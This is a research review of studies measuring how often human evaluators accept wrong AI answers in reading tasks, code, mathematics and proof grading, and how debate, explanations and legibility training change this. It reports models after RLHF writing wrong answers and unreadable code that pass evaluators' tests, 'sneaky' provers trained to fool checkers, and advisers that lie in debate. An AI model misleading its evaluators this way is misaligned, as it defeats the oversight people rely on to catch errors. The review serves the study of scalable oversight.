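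GPT-4 lied clumsily, repeating quotations it had already used. Michael and colleagues suggest that catching it in a lie let evaluators work out which side it had to defend. But evaluators also distrusted GPT-4 when it was right, accepting only 74% of its right answers, compared with about 88% for human advisers if exactly half of those advisers were defending the right answer. Based on these rates, evaluators could tell right answers from wrong ones somewhat better with GPT-4 (d′ of about 1.8) than with human advisers (1.4), but much of the difference in false acceptance came from their greater readiness to reject any answer GPT-4 gave.

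*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a more persuasive adviser. GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince. Twenty-one evaluators, selected from 30, answered 47 questions. People were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two options, and 78% of the time with a single adviser.

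Khan and colleagues don't give a number for the false acceptance rate, but it must lie between 22% and 44%. The 78% is the average of evaluators' accuracy with right advisers and with wrong ones, and accuracy was lower with wrong ones. Evaluators would have accepted 22% of wrong answers if they had done equally well with both, and 44% if they had accepted every right answer. When Khan and colleagues repeated the experiment with two less persuasive models, the gap between the two accuracies was smaller.

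The main cause of mistakes was missing evidence. Khan and colleagues found that in 74% of the cases where evaluators chose wrongly after hearing a single adviser, the evaluators had failed to get the adviser to reveal a key part of the text. Only 14% involved trusting an adviser who had given no plausible evidence. Michael and colleagues found that missing evidence was also the problem in 52% of mistakes with human advisers. If an adviser produces no evidence against their own answer, the evaluator can't tell whether there is none or the adviser is hiding it.

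An opponent can supply that evidence, and debate did help in this setting. Accuracy rose from 74% to 84% in a study by Michael and colleagues, where people argued both sides, and from 78% to 88% in one by Khan and colleagues, where GPT-4-Turbo did. Michael and colleagues found no benefit when ordinary GPT-4 was the debater (78% with debate and 80% with a single adviser). These results don't necessarily contradict those of Parrish and colleagues, whose comparison group already had the passage and well-chosen quotations, so the arguments had less to add.

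Some of the remaining mistakes may be due to flawed questions. Both studies used only questions on which all the unhurried readers had agreed, yet the debaters in Michael and colleagues' study, who had read the stories, considered about 3% of the gold labels wrong and another 10% open to argument. Michael and colleagues estimate that even an excellent evaluator would match the gold label only about 92.5% of the time.

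### How access to the passage changes the task

| Study and condition | What the evaluator could read | Time or length | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, before RLHF | Passage and one argument | 3 minutes | 41–47% |
| Wen and colleagues, after RLHF | Passage and one argument | 3 minutes | 65–70% |
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Passage, quotations, both arguments | 90 seconds | 28–32% |
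| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Passage, quotations, both arguments | 5 minutes | 13–21% |
| Michael and colleagues, human adviser | One side's arguments and genuine quotations | About 4 rounds | 40% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 adviser | One side's arguments and genuine quotations | About 4 rounds | 13% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo adviser | One side's arguments and genuine quotations | 3 rounds | 22–44% |

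Evaluators who had the passage and a single argument accepted at least as many wrong answers as those who never saw the passage, and far more after the model was trained with RLHF. Having the passage can't have made people worse at the task, so other differences between the studies must explain the result.

One likely reason is that evaluators without the passage could trust the quotations. The software compared each quotation with the text and flagged any that didn't match, so an adviser could leave things out but could not pass off an invented quotation as genuine. Wen and colleagues left evaluators to check this themselves within the three minutes they had for the whole task. When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the evaluator, it was least accurate when it saw arguments without quotations and most accurate when it saw only quotations. People may well respond differently, but most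 of the human evaluators who answered a survey reported relying mainly on quotations.

Evaluators without the passage also had more chances to notice a problem. In the study by Michael and colleagues, they could question the adviser for as many rounds as they liked, though each round slightly lowered their score, and they learned the right answer after every session. They also knew that a single adviser would be wrong half the time, so they had good reason to be suspicious. The model used by Wen and colleagues was wrong about as often, but evaluators couldn't tell that from its fluent arguments.

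The two kinds of task therefore test different weaknesses. An evaluator who has the passage but little time can in principle find the contrary evidence, but may not look in the right place. If the evaluator can't see the passage and the adviser withholds that evidence, more time doesn't help. The first task resembles a hurried rater checking a summary or a contract. The second is more like a layperson consulting an expert, and researchers use it to imitate a future in which AI systems know things that their evaluators don't.

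All four debate and adviser studies relied mainly or entirely on science fiction stories, so evaluators had little outside knowledge to help or mislead them. More recently, *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) compared debate with a single adviser on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, topics on which people already have opinions. Debate again led to more accurate judgements, but the benefit depended on people's prior beliefs. On COVID-19 claims, accuracy improved by up to 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs, but by 4.7% among sceptics who had initially misjudged the claims.

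## Programs: checking by running the code

In the programming half of Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators could run the programs they judged, but they still accepted 29.6% of the model's wrong programs before RLHF and 47.9% after it. One might expect far lower rates than for answers about a long text, because running a program shows whether its output for a given input is right, however convincing the code looks.

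The APPS problems resemble those in programming contests. Each describes an input and the output that a program must produce for it. In one, the program must determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no cash can give change to everyone in a queue. The ten evaluators were computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience, and some had tried competitive programming. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own inputs. Wen and colleagues disabled copying so that nobody could paste the code into ChatGPT.

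After RLHF, approval rose by 14.3 points although the share of correct programs barely changed. The evaluation error rate rose by almost the same amount, from 31.3% to 45.7%. Nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs, because accepting more correct ones would have lowered the error rate. The evaluators' ability to tell right programs from wrong ones, measured by d′, fell by about 0.5.

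The statistical evidence is weaker than for reading. The 18.3-point increase has a 95% interval of about 5 to 32 points, based on roughly 100 wrong programs from each version of the model. That interval assumes independent judgements, but the same ten people made all of them, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The paired t-test on evaluation error gave a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, because the error rate rose for nine of the ten evaluators. If each evaluator had been equally likely to get better or worse, at least nine of the ten would have moved in the same direction only about 2% of the time.

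### Why running the code did not protect evaluators

A test shows only what a program does with one input. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, compared with an average of 34 in APPS, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. Before RLHF, wrong programs typically failed an evaluator's first test. After RLHF, which rewarded the model for passing two simple tests, they could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote.

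One published example shows two wrong programs for the same problem, which involves a series of questions about positions in a list of numbers. The earlier version of the model put the main decision in a short, separate function called "check". Evaluators could read that function and easily find the mistake. The version trained with RLHF used complex nested loops and conditions, with no separate functions. Evaluators could not follow the logic, so they put more effort into writing tests, all of which the program passed.

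The unreadable program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the one that evaluators caught. If an evaluator had picked three tests at random from the full set, the unreadable program would have passed all three only about 2% of the time, and the other program about 20% of the time. The evaluators' own tests gave the opposite result, so they must have been easier than a random sample, and the unreadable program happened to pass them.

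People have a good reason to write easy tests. A test is only useful if they know the correct output, which they usually have to work out by hand. They can easily work out whether the cinema clerk can serve a queue of five people, but the problem allows queues of up to 100,000, which nobody can work through in ten minutes. Evaluators can therefore confirm only that a program handles small inputs, even though a correct program must handle every permitted input.

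The unreadable code in the example was part of a pattern. Wen and colleagues compared the wrong programs from both versions and found that those written after RLHF had fewer separate functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program's branches and loops.

RLHF also removed some errors that people know to look for. Evaluators often began by searching for lines likely to fail in unusual cases. In the cinema problem, the earlier version of the model wrote a program that looked up what the previous two customers had paid without checking that there were any. Evaluators quickly noticed this and rejected the program, expecting it to crash. It would not have crashed, because Python counts a position before the start of a list back from the end, but it could have given the first customer change from the people at the back of the queue. The later version's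 program checked that earlier customers existed. One evaluator found nothing suspicious in it, wrote five tests, and accepted it when it passed them all, although it was wrong.

Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540 before) and wrote slightly more tests, with more varied inputs, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. When they accepted a wrong program after RLHF, they mostly chose 75% confidence, whereas evaluators in the reading task more often chose 100%.

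### Professional contractors with more time

More experienced people with more time also miss errors. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied contractors from the group OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, and could run the code and consult manuals.

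To create most of the errors, a contractor took a program written by ChatGPT, added a subtle bug and described it as if they had found it in a review. Another contractor then reviewed the program without knowing about the bug, and raters who had the description judged whether the review mentioned it. McAleese and colleagues show the detection rates in a bar chart but give no percentage for the contractors. They report that ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to write such reviews, both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did.

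The researchers thought the main reason was that the contractors wrote short reviews with few comments, despite the time they spent. Some contractors also lacked knowledge the task required, such as how a particular Python library works, and some bugs were hard to spot. A reviewer can miss the planted bug and still reject the program for another fault, so a missed bug is not quite the same as a false acceptance.

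The planted bugs were probably harder to find than typical ones. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to check that an AI reviewer missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably subtler. For comparison, they collected natural bugs from programs that a rater had already marked down for a clear fault. These were easier to find and less severe, but they included only bugs that somebody had noticed. Neither collection contains the natural bugs that nobody noticed, which matter most for false acceptance.

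McAleese and colleagues also looked at answers in ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. When a second contractor rated such answers without help, only 6% received a substantially lower rating. The share was 24% when CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem and a contractor saw that claim while reviewing the answer. The two figures cover different sets of answers, because the 24% includes only those CriticGPT had objected to, but they still suggest that a second unaided reviewer misses many of the errors that the first one missed.

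Contractors had particular trouble judging code they could not run. McAleese and colleagues gave them pairs of solutions to contest problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and 20 minutes to pick the right one. Accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and reviews by an early AI critic did not help significantly. OpenAI later wrote that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was unsuitable for practical use. OpenAI's newer AI reviewers read the whole project and run code.

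### Answers that mix code and explanation

Programmers often ask for an explanation along with the code, and they can't check the explanation by running a test. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) collected answers from the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. They compared each answer with the accepted human answer, official documentation and other sources, and found errors in 52%.

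Twelve people, eleven students and one professional software engineer, then judged some of the answers. They had 20 minutes for up to eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered wrongly. For each question they rated ChatGPT's answer and a human one without being told which was which. They failed to recognise wrong ChatGPT answers 39% of the time.

This rate is based on very little data. The participants rated 56 ChatGPT answers. If the five wrong answers received a proportional share of those ratings, they were rated about 35 times, which gives the rate a 95% interval of roughly 25% to 56%. The participants answered five questions on average, which left about two minutes for each answer. But they could skip unfamiliar topics, and they could compare ChatGPT's answer with the human one. Four of the 12 said they had made that comparison.

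All participants ran code from at least one answer, but running it would not have exposed most of the errors that Kabir and colleagues found in the full collection. Of the answers with errors, 54% were based on a misunderstanding of the question, 36% contained a false statement and 28% contained faulty code, with some answers in more than one group. Only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors, which usually stop a program from running. Another 48% were errors in logic, and 39% involved misusing a library or function or inventing one.

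A misunderstanding of the question is especially hard to catch by testing, because the code may work but solve a different problem. One person asked why the file-upload area on a web page was not working. ChatGPT wrote about file locations and other irrelevant causes, while the human answer was to add an identifier to the upload field. Kabir and colleagues do not report which kinds of error their 12 participants missed, but they observed that people often missed errors when checking an answer meant running it in a programming environment or reading long documentation.

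When asked why they had believed wrong answers, seven participants mentioned the logical explanations and the thorough, readable solutions. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but familiarity with a topic was not significantly related to missing an error. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

### Judging tests that an AI has written

If people write too few tests, an AI could write more, but someone then has to judge whether those tests are right. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) suggests that programmers do this badly. Assertions are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result and raise an error if it isn't. In the experiment, 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, saw a series of short functions with AI-written assertions.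 They had to assume that each function was correct and decide whether the assertion described it properly.

Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the wrong ones. This gives a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about −0.3, so they were poor at telling correct assertions from wrong ones and leaned towards accepting. These rates come from 86 people, compared with 10 in the study by Wen and colleagues and 12 in the study by Kabir and colleagues.

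One function returned the items that two lists had in common, sorted and without repeats. The wrong assertion looked reasonable, but it required the result to include repeats from the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is [1], but the assertion required [1, 1] and would have reported an error in a correct program. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion rejected it.

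The programmers took less time to accept wrong assertions (97 seconds) than to reject them (123 seconds), and were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experience or skill in Python made people more accurate. Explanations in plain English didn't improve accuracy overall either. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion checked, people were less accurate than with an exact explanation, but more confident than with no explanation.

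Ten other programmers thought aloud as they did the task. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be wrong, they worked through an example that would make it fail. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected a fault and used the example to confirm it. This helps explain why people miss errors, since someone who looks for a counterexample mainly after becoming suspicious is unlikely to find an error in code that looks fine.

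Complicated code seems to make this worse. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a code change. Developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. Labelling the change as human-written or AI-written had no statistically supported effect. The result fits the example of the unreadable program, but it is stronger evidence that complexity itself raises false acceptance, because the researchers varied complexity on purpose.

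### Security flaws

A program can do everything its user asked for and still be open to attack. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its solution checked whether a file's full address began with "/safedir", so it would also open a file in "/safedir-old". An evaluator who tries one file inside "/safedir" and one in an unrelated place will see the function open the first and refuse the second. To find the flaw, the evaluator has to look for ways an attacker could get around the check.

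Security flaws are common in programs that pass their tests. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites BaxBench, a benchmark in which models write the server side of web applications. Attackers could exploit roughly half of the programs that worked correctly. An evaluator who checks only whether the programs work will also approve the insecure ones.

There is less evidence on how often people notice errors. In an experiment by Perry and colleagues with 47 participants, those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Because they were writing code with help, this is evidence of overreliance rather than false acceptance. *HiLDe* (2025) tested a tool for steering an AI's choices as it writes code. One participant accepted security flaws from an ordinary assistant and reported high confidence in the result. Five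 participants who used the ordinary assistant wrongly assumed that something was correct because it occurred often.

### Professional review of AI-written changes

In professional software projects, a developer usually reviews a change before it becomes part of the program. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. If doubts remained, 44% would block an AI-written change and 19% would block a human-written one. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation, even when the automated tests had passed. The question about AI always came second and mentioned human explanation, which may have exaggerated the difference.

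Records of actual reviews are less reassuring. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, which are programs that carry out whole tasks on their own. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Over the same period, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, and the typical AI-written change did not get smaller.

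Reviewers seem to be paying less attention to human-written code as well. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines in projects by prominent AI developers. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes made with AI and to 46% for changes with no detected AI use.

None of these records label the code as right or wrong, so they don't show whether the rise in approval means that reviewers accept more wrong code. Reviewers may instead have learned which changes they can safely approve. If they were letting more bugs through, more repairs should follow, but two studies found no clear sign of this. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that developers at one company followed AI-written changes with a bug fix within a week 5.3 points more often than other changes.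 But they also followed them with a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the changes that introduced them and found no higher risk for changes by AI agents.

This is indirect evidence against a large increase in harm. Both studies can count only bugs that somebody found, and the first study's data could not show whether a fix concerned the same code as the earlier change. They also compare AI-written code with human-written code, so they could show no difference even if reviewers accepted most of the wrong changes from both.

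### Older rates and current models

Kabir and colleagues measured the 52% error rate on GPT-3.5, so it doesn't show how often current models are wrong. Wen and colleagues measured their 29.6% and 47.9% using a model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards. Even the 2026 experiment used assertions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its 51% is recent data about people but not about recent AI errors.

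The false acceptance rates could have risen or fallen since they were measured. Current models make fewer of the simple mistakes that an evaluator's first test exposes, which would raise the rate if the remaining errors are harder to find. Clearer code would lower the rate. AI reviewers that run code and point out faults would also lower it if people can tell the real faults from the invented ones.

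Evaluators' limits have changed less. A person still has to know the right output for a test to be useful, and still tends to test what already looks suspicious. The programs in these experiments were also short, and McAleese and colleagues excluded projects with more than one file. Agents now change several files at once, and a reviewer may have to understand code outside the change to see that the change is wrong.

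## Step-by-step solutions in mathematics and science

Unlike someone testing a program, an evaluator can check a worked solution in mathematics or science without knowing the right answer in advance. Confirming every step confirms the answer, even if the evaluator could never have found it themselves. But they have to be able to follow the steps in the time they have.

### Legibility, correctness and persuasiveness

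Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, call a solution legible if it is clear and easy enough to check that a reader would spot any error. Legibility differs from correctness, because a correct solution can be impossible to follow and a wrong one can be clear enough that its mistake is obvious. It also differs from persuasiveness, because a solution can convince people without giving them a real chance to find its errors.

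*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI's summary of its study, includes two wrong solutions to a school problem, the second harder to catch than the first. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A model trained to write convincing wrong solutions correctly worked out that Shawna is 9, but then gave 5 × 9 as 36. Anyone who checks that line will see the error. After more training, the model wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, so an evaluator who checks only the arithmetic will accept the solution. To find the mistake, they have to reread the problem and notice that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, not five.

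Legibility, according to Kirchner and colleagues, requires that the person or program checking solutions accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones, even when a model has made the wrong ones look right. In signal detection theory, this means that legible solutions give evaluators high discrimination (d′), while merely persuasive ones lead them to accept more solutions, right or wrong. Neither requirement concerns how the model found the answer, just as the validity of a proof doesn't depend on how its author came up with it.

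### School problems in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems and rewarded it only for the right final answer. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible.

The researchers then asked contractors to judge solutions from before this training and from two points during it. The full experiment, which also covered a second kind of training, collected 15,983 judgements from 75 contractors, after excluding four who did no better than chance. The contractors had 45 seconds for each solution and could not use a calculator, scratch paper or the internet. They had to answer "true" or "false", guessing if they ran out of time. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The researchers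 paid them for completing the work and didn't tell them whether their verdicts were right, so there was no penalty for carelessness.

Contractors made nearly twice as many errors when judging the highly trained model's solutions as when judging the less trained model's, according to OpenAI's summary. They also took longer to reach correct verdicts. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not solve reliably, where wrong answers are most common. The result shows that solutions can become harder to judge even when training rewards correct answers rather than evaluators' approval.

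"Twice as many errors" refers to the overall evaluation error rate, and Kirchner and colleagues don't report separate rates for right and wrong solutions. Suppose the error rate had risen from 20% to 38% on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The false acceptance rate would have risen by 36 points if all the extra errors came from contractors accepting wrong solutions, and not at all if they all came from contractors rejecting right ones.

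The truth is probably somewhere in between. Before the training, contractors could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones, so they presumably accepted far fewer than half of the wrong ones. Once they could not follow a solution, they had to guess, and people who guess evenly accept half of wrong solutions. But some contractors may have rejected solutions because they couldn't understand them, including some that were right.

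The instructions may also have added to the errors. Contractors had to judge whether the whole solution was valid, but the gold label depended only on the final answer. If a solution reached the right answer through muddled reasoning, a contractor who followed the instructions and rejected it was counted as wrong. Such cases were probably more common late in training, when most answers were right but the text was hard to understand.

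The researchers left out problems for which all 128 sampled solutions were right or all were wrong, about a third of the total. This removed the easiest problems, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be for typical school problems.

### The legibility tax

To keep solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues tried a second kind of training, based on a game between a large model that writes solutions (the prover) and a much smaller one that judges them (the verifier). They trained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, then instructed the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". They rewarded the helpful prover for right solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be right, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that it rated the same way. They added the new solutions to the verifier's next round of training, so a trick that worked in one round was less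 likely to work in the next. They hoped that solutions a weak model could check would also be easier for people to check.

The training worked for the helpful solutions. Over several rounds, contractors judged them more accurately and quickly, and by the end they did as well as they had on solutions written before the training began. But the model gained only half as much accuracy as the one trained solely for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts it at about 20 percentage points, with 60% of problems solved instead of 80%.

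There is much less evidence about the sneaky solutions. The paper's summary states that people judged them less accurately as training went on, but this finding comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Only ten contractors took part, and they had a minute for each solution. They judged the rounds in order over about a month, so they could have improved with practice or grown tired, and fatigue alone could explain the decline. A reliable error rate on the sneaky solutions would have been close to a false acceptance rate, because nearly all of them were wrong.

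Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the tax might be avoidable if one model solved the problem and another rewrote the solution for readers. Kim and Lee built such a system by first training a solver only to get the right answer, then training a "translator" to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them, without changing the answer. They also trained the translator, like the prover in the earlier game, to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, so that the verifier would learn to reject them.

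On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, so rewriting lost almost no accuracy. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee's version of the older method was only 22.3% accurate, although they note that this model could not reason before writing its solution, which may have lowered its accuracy. All of these models were small, with 7 billion parameters.

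Kim and Lee didn't test the rewritten solutions on people. The solutions became shorter and more structured, which could make them more legible or just more persuasive. A translator that keeps the solver's answer also keeps its mistakes, so about 43% of the rewritten solutions were still wrong. In Kim and Lee's proof, an ideal verifier rejects all of these, but a hurried person might accept more of them than before the rewrite because they no longer look muddled.

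### Exam problems with different kinds of explanation

Palod and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong answers to problems that most of their participants could not solve. They took mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, and recruited high-school graduates through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each participant judged whether eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, were correct. Four were. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgment, and the study took about 20 minutes.

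Palod and colleagues randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either the model's full reasoning (its "reasoning trace"), a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. Other models wrote the summaries and arguments.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | False acceptance rate | d′ (calculated) |
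|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.4 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.6 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.5 |

Palod and colleagues report the acceptance rates. Because half the answers were wrong, the false acceptance rate can also be calculated as 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy, where recall is the share of right answers accepted. Their figures for recall and accuracy give 53%, 58%, 55%, 52% and 47%, within about a point of the reported rates.

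People in every group accepted roughly half of the wrong answers, and the differences between groups are small compared with the sampling error. Each rate is based on about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so its 95% interval extends about ten points in either direction. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted wrong answers 7 points less often than people who saw the answer alone, but the interval for that difference runs from about 21 points less often to about 7 points more often. A study would need about 730 judgements of wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points.

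### Did only two-sided explanations help?

Palod and colleagues conclude that arguments for and against were the only kind of explanation that helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They point out that the group shown these arguments accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the group with no explanation. But so did the groups shown a summary or the reasoning trace. The summary group accepted 66.0% of right answers and 51.0% of wrong ones. The reasoning trace group's false acceptance rate was only 0.2 points lower than that of the group with no explanation.

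The d′ values don't support the conclusion either. People shown the reasoning trace were at least as good at telling right answers from wrong ones (0.6) as people shown arguments on both sides (0.5). Their false acceptance rate was higher because they were more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Even the improvement in d′ from no explanation to two-sided arguments, about 0.4, is uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.9.

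Palod and colleagues also ran regressions that allow for differences between participants and between questions. In these, people who saw two-sided arguments gave significantly more correct verdicts than people who saw no explanation (p = 0.032). Accuracy was practically the same with two-sided arguments as with the reasoning trace (p = 0.93), so the trace probably helped about as much.

The regressions provide some evidence that people accept wrong answers more often after a one-sided argument than after arguments on both sides. The odds were 1.73 times as high, with a 95% interval from 1.11 to 2.70. A simple comparison of the two rates is less conclusive, with a difference of 11 points and an interval from about −3 to 25. The regression is better suited to data in which each person judges several answers. But Palod and colleagues made 12 such comparisons of people's verdicts, so one or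 two could well be significant by chance.

In the paper's results, false trust (the share of accepted answers that were wrong) was lower with a reasoning trace (41.9%) than with the answer alone (47.3%), although the introduction states that traces significantly increased it compared with no explanation. The trace did not change how often people accepted wrong answers, but it raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points. This is a useful effect if it is real, although people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

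Two-sided arguments could help for a simple reason: they remind people that an answer may be wrong. In one published example, the question asks for the value of an integral and the model's answer is right. The case against it lists mistakes that someone could have made, such as misusing a symmetry or getting a sign wrong, but does not find one in the solution. Such a list tells an evaluator where to look, but a person who can't do the calculation gains little from it. (Two-sided explanations may work differently in fact-checking, where people can recognise a false claim from other knowledge.)

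### When an explanation seems to make sense

After each verdict, participants said whether the reasoning trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They accepted 87% of the model's answers when they said it had helped and 36% when they said it hadn't.

People accepted about 84% of wrong answers when they found the trace helpful and 22% when they did not. These false acceptance rates are calculated from the accuracy and the share of accepted answers that were wrong, both of which Palod and colleagues report. People were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they found the trace unhelpful (d′ of about 0.8, compared with 0.2).

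A feeling of understanding may therefore be a poor sign that a solution is right. But participants rated the trace after giving their verdict, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer. The two groups of answers also differ, since participants chose which traces to call helpful. Testing this would require an experiment that varies how clear the trace is while keeping the answer the same.

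Knowing the subject probably helped more than any explanation. Among people who saw only the answer, those who said they immediately knew how to solve the problem judged the answer correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47% for those who said they couldn't solve it. The 80% figure is based on few responses, because Palod and colleagues chose problems that participants would find hard.

### Experts who grade proofs

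Mathematicians who grade AI-written proofs have far more knowledge and time, but they also sometimes disagree or change their minds. In research mathematics a proof is often the whole answer, so the grader has to decide whether every step follows instead of comparing a number with an answer key.

In the First Proof project, mathematicians give AI systems research problems whose solutions they have found but not published. OpenAI tried the first ten problems in February 2026, and Scientific American reported that its chief scientist said six of its solutions were likely to be correct. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which OpenAI published within a week, listed five likely correct proofs. OpenAI had believed its proof of problem 2 was correct, but now considered it wrong after comments from the organisers and other mathematicians. Its researchers had reason to hope that the proof was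 right, but they had also chosen to publish it where experts would look for mistakes.

The organisers also had trouble, and found some of the first solutions nearly impossible to check, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the models made mistakes that no person who understood the terminology would make. Mathematicians normally take an author's command of the language as a sign that the author can be trusted with routine steps, but this shortcut can fail with AI-written proofs.

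For the second round, the organisers recruited 30 experts and gave each proof to two or three of them, without revealing which system had written it. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that the proofs tended to give routine steps in careful detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. Some appealed to "standard arguments" for a crucial claim, or cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. A grader who checks only a sample of the steps can wrongly accept such a proof. If one of a proof's 40 steps is wrong, a grader who checks ten at random will find it only a quarter of the time. An expert who knows which step is hard does better by going straight to it.

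Other studies have measured how often graders agree. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a collection of research-level problems, several people independently graded solutions to 43 questions. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was right, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the solution contained incorrect logic. Two graders who chose yes or no by coin flip would agree 50% of the time.

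If two graders disagree on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, one of them must be wrong, so disagreement in 33.3% of comparisons means an average error rate of at least 16.7%. Some of these errors will be false alarms rather than missed flaws. The question's usual grader may do better because that person knows the specific topic. In *GTBench* (2026), which tests models on graph theory, two experts agreed only moderately, with Cohen's kappa scores of 0.57 and 0.52 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

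Comparisons with AI graders suggest that people also miss some flaws. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that an automatic grader could detect details that human graders might overlook, but it sometimes missed large logical errors and marked down unusual correct proofs. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared AI and human verdicts on 1,000 proofs. In 76 cases, the human grader passed a proof that the AI graders failed. Another AI model, GPT-5.5, reviewed 15 of these without being told which verdict was whose, and agreed with the AI graders on eight.

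If that proportion held for all 76, human graders would have passed about 40 faulty proofs. But the sample is tiny, and GPT-5.5 might share the other models' mistakes. Some disputes were about standards, such as whether a competition solution may use a known theorem without proving it. The study is therefore only weak evidence about how often experts accept wrong proofs.

None of these studies gives a false acceptance rate for expert graders. Calculating one would require reference labels more reliable than the experts' own verdicts. Researchers could use only the proofs on which several experts agree, but this leaves out the difficult cases. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) applied this method to First Proof's second round, after excluding one of the four systems, and kept only 16 proofs, 13 flawed and three correct.

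Better models will make such a study take more work, because experts would have to read many good proofs to find enough flawed ones. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in First Proof's third round, in October 2026, the best system passed nine of ten problems and GPT-6 Astra passed seven. A proof could pass with small errors if they were easy to correct.

### Formal proof checking

A computer can check some mathematics if the proof is written in a formal language, such as that of the program Lean. Every step must follow from definitions, assumptions or earlier results by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if one is missing. Fluent writing can't make an invalid argument pass, and a phrase such as "standard arguments" can't replace a proof.

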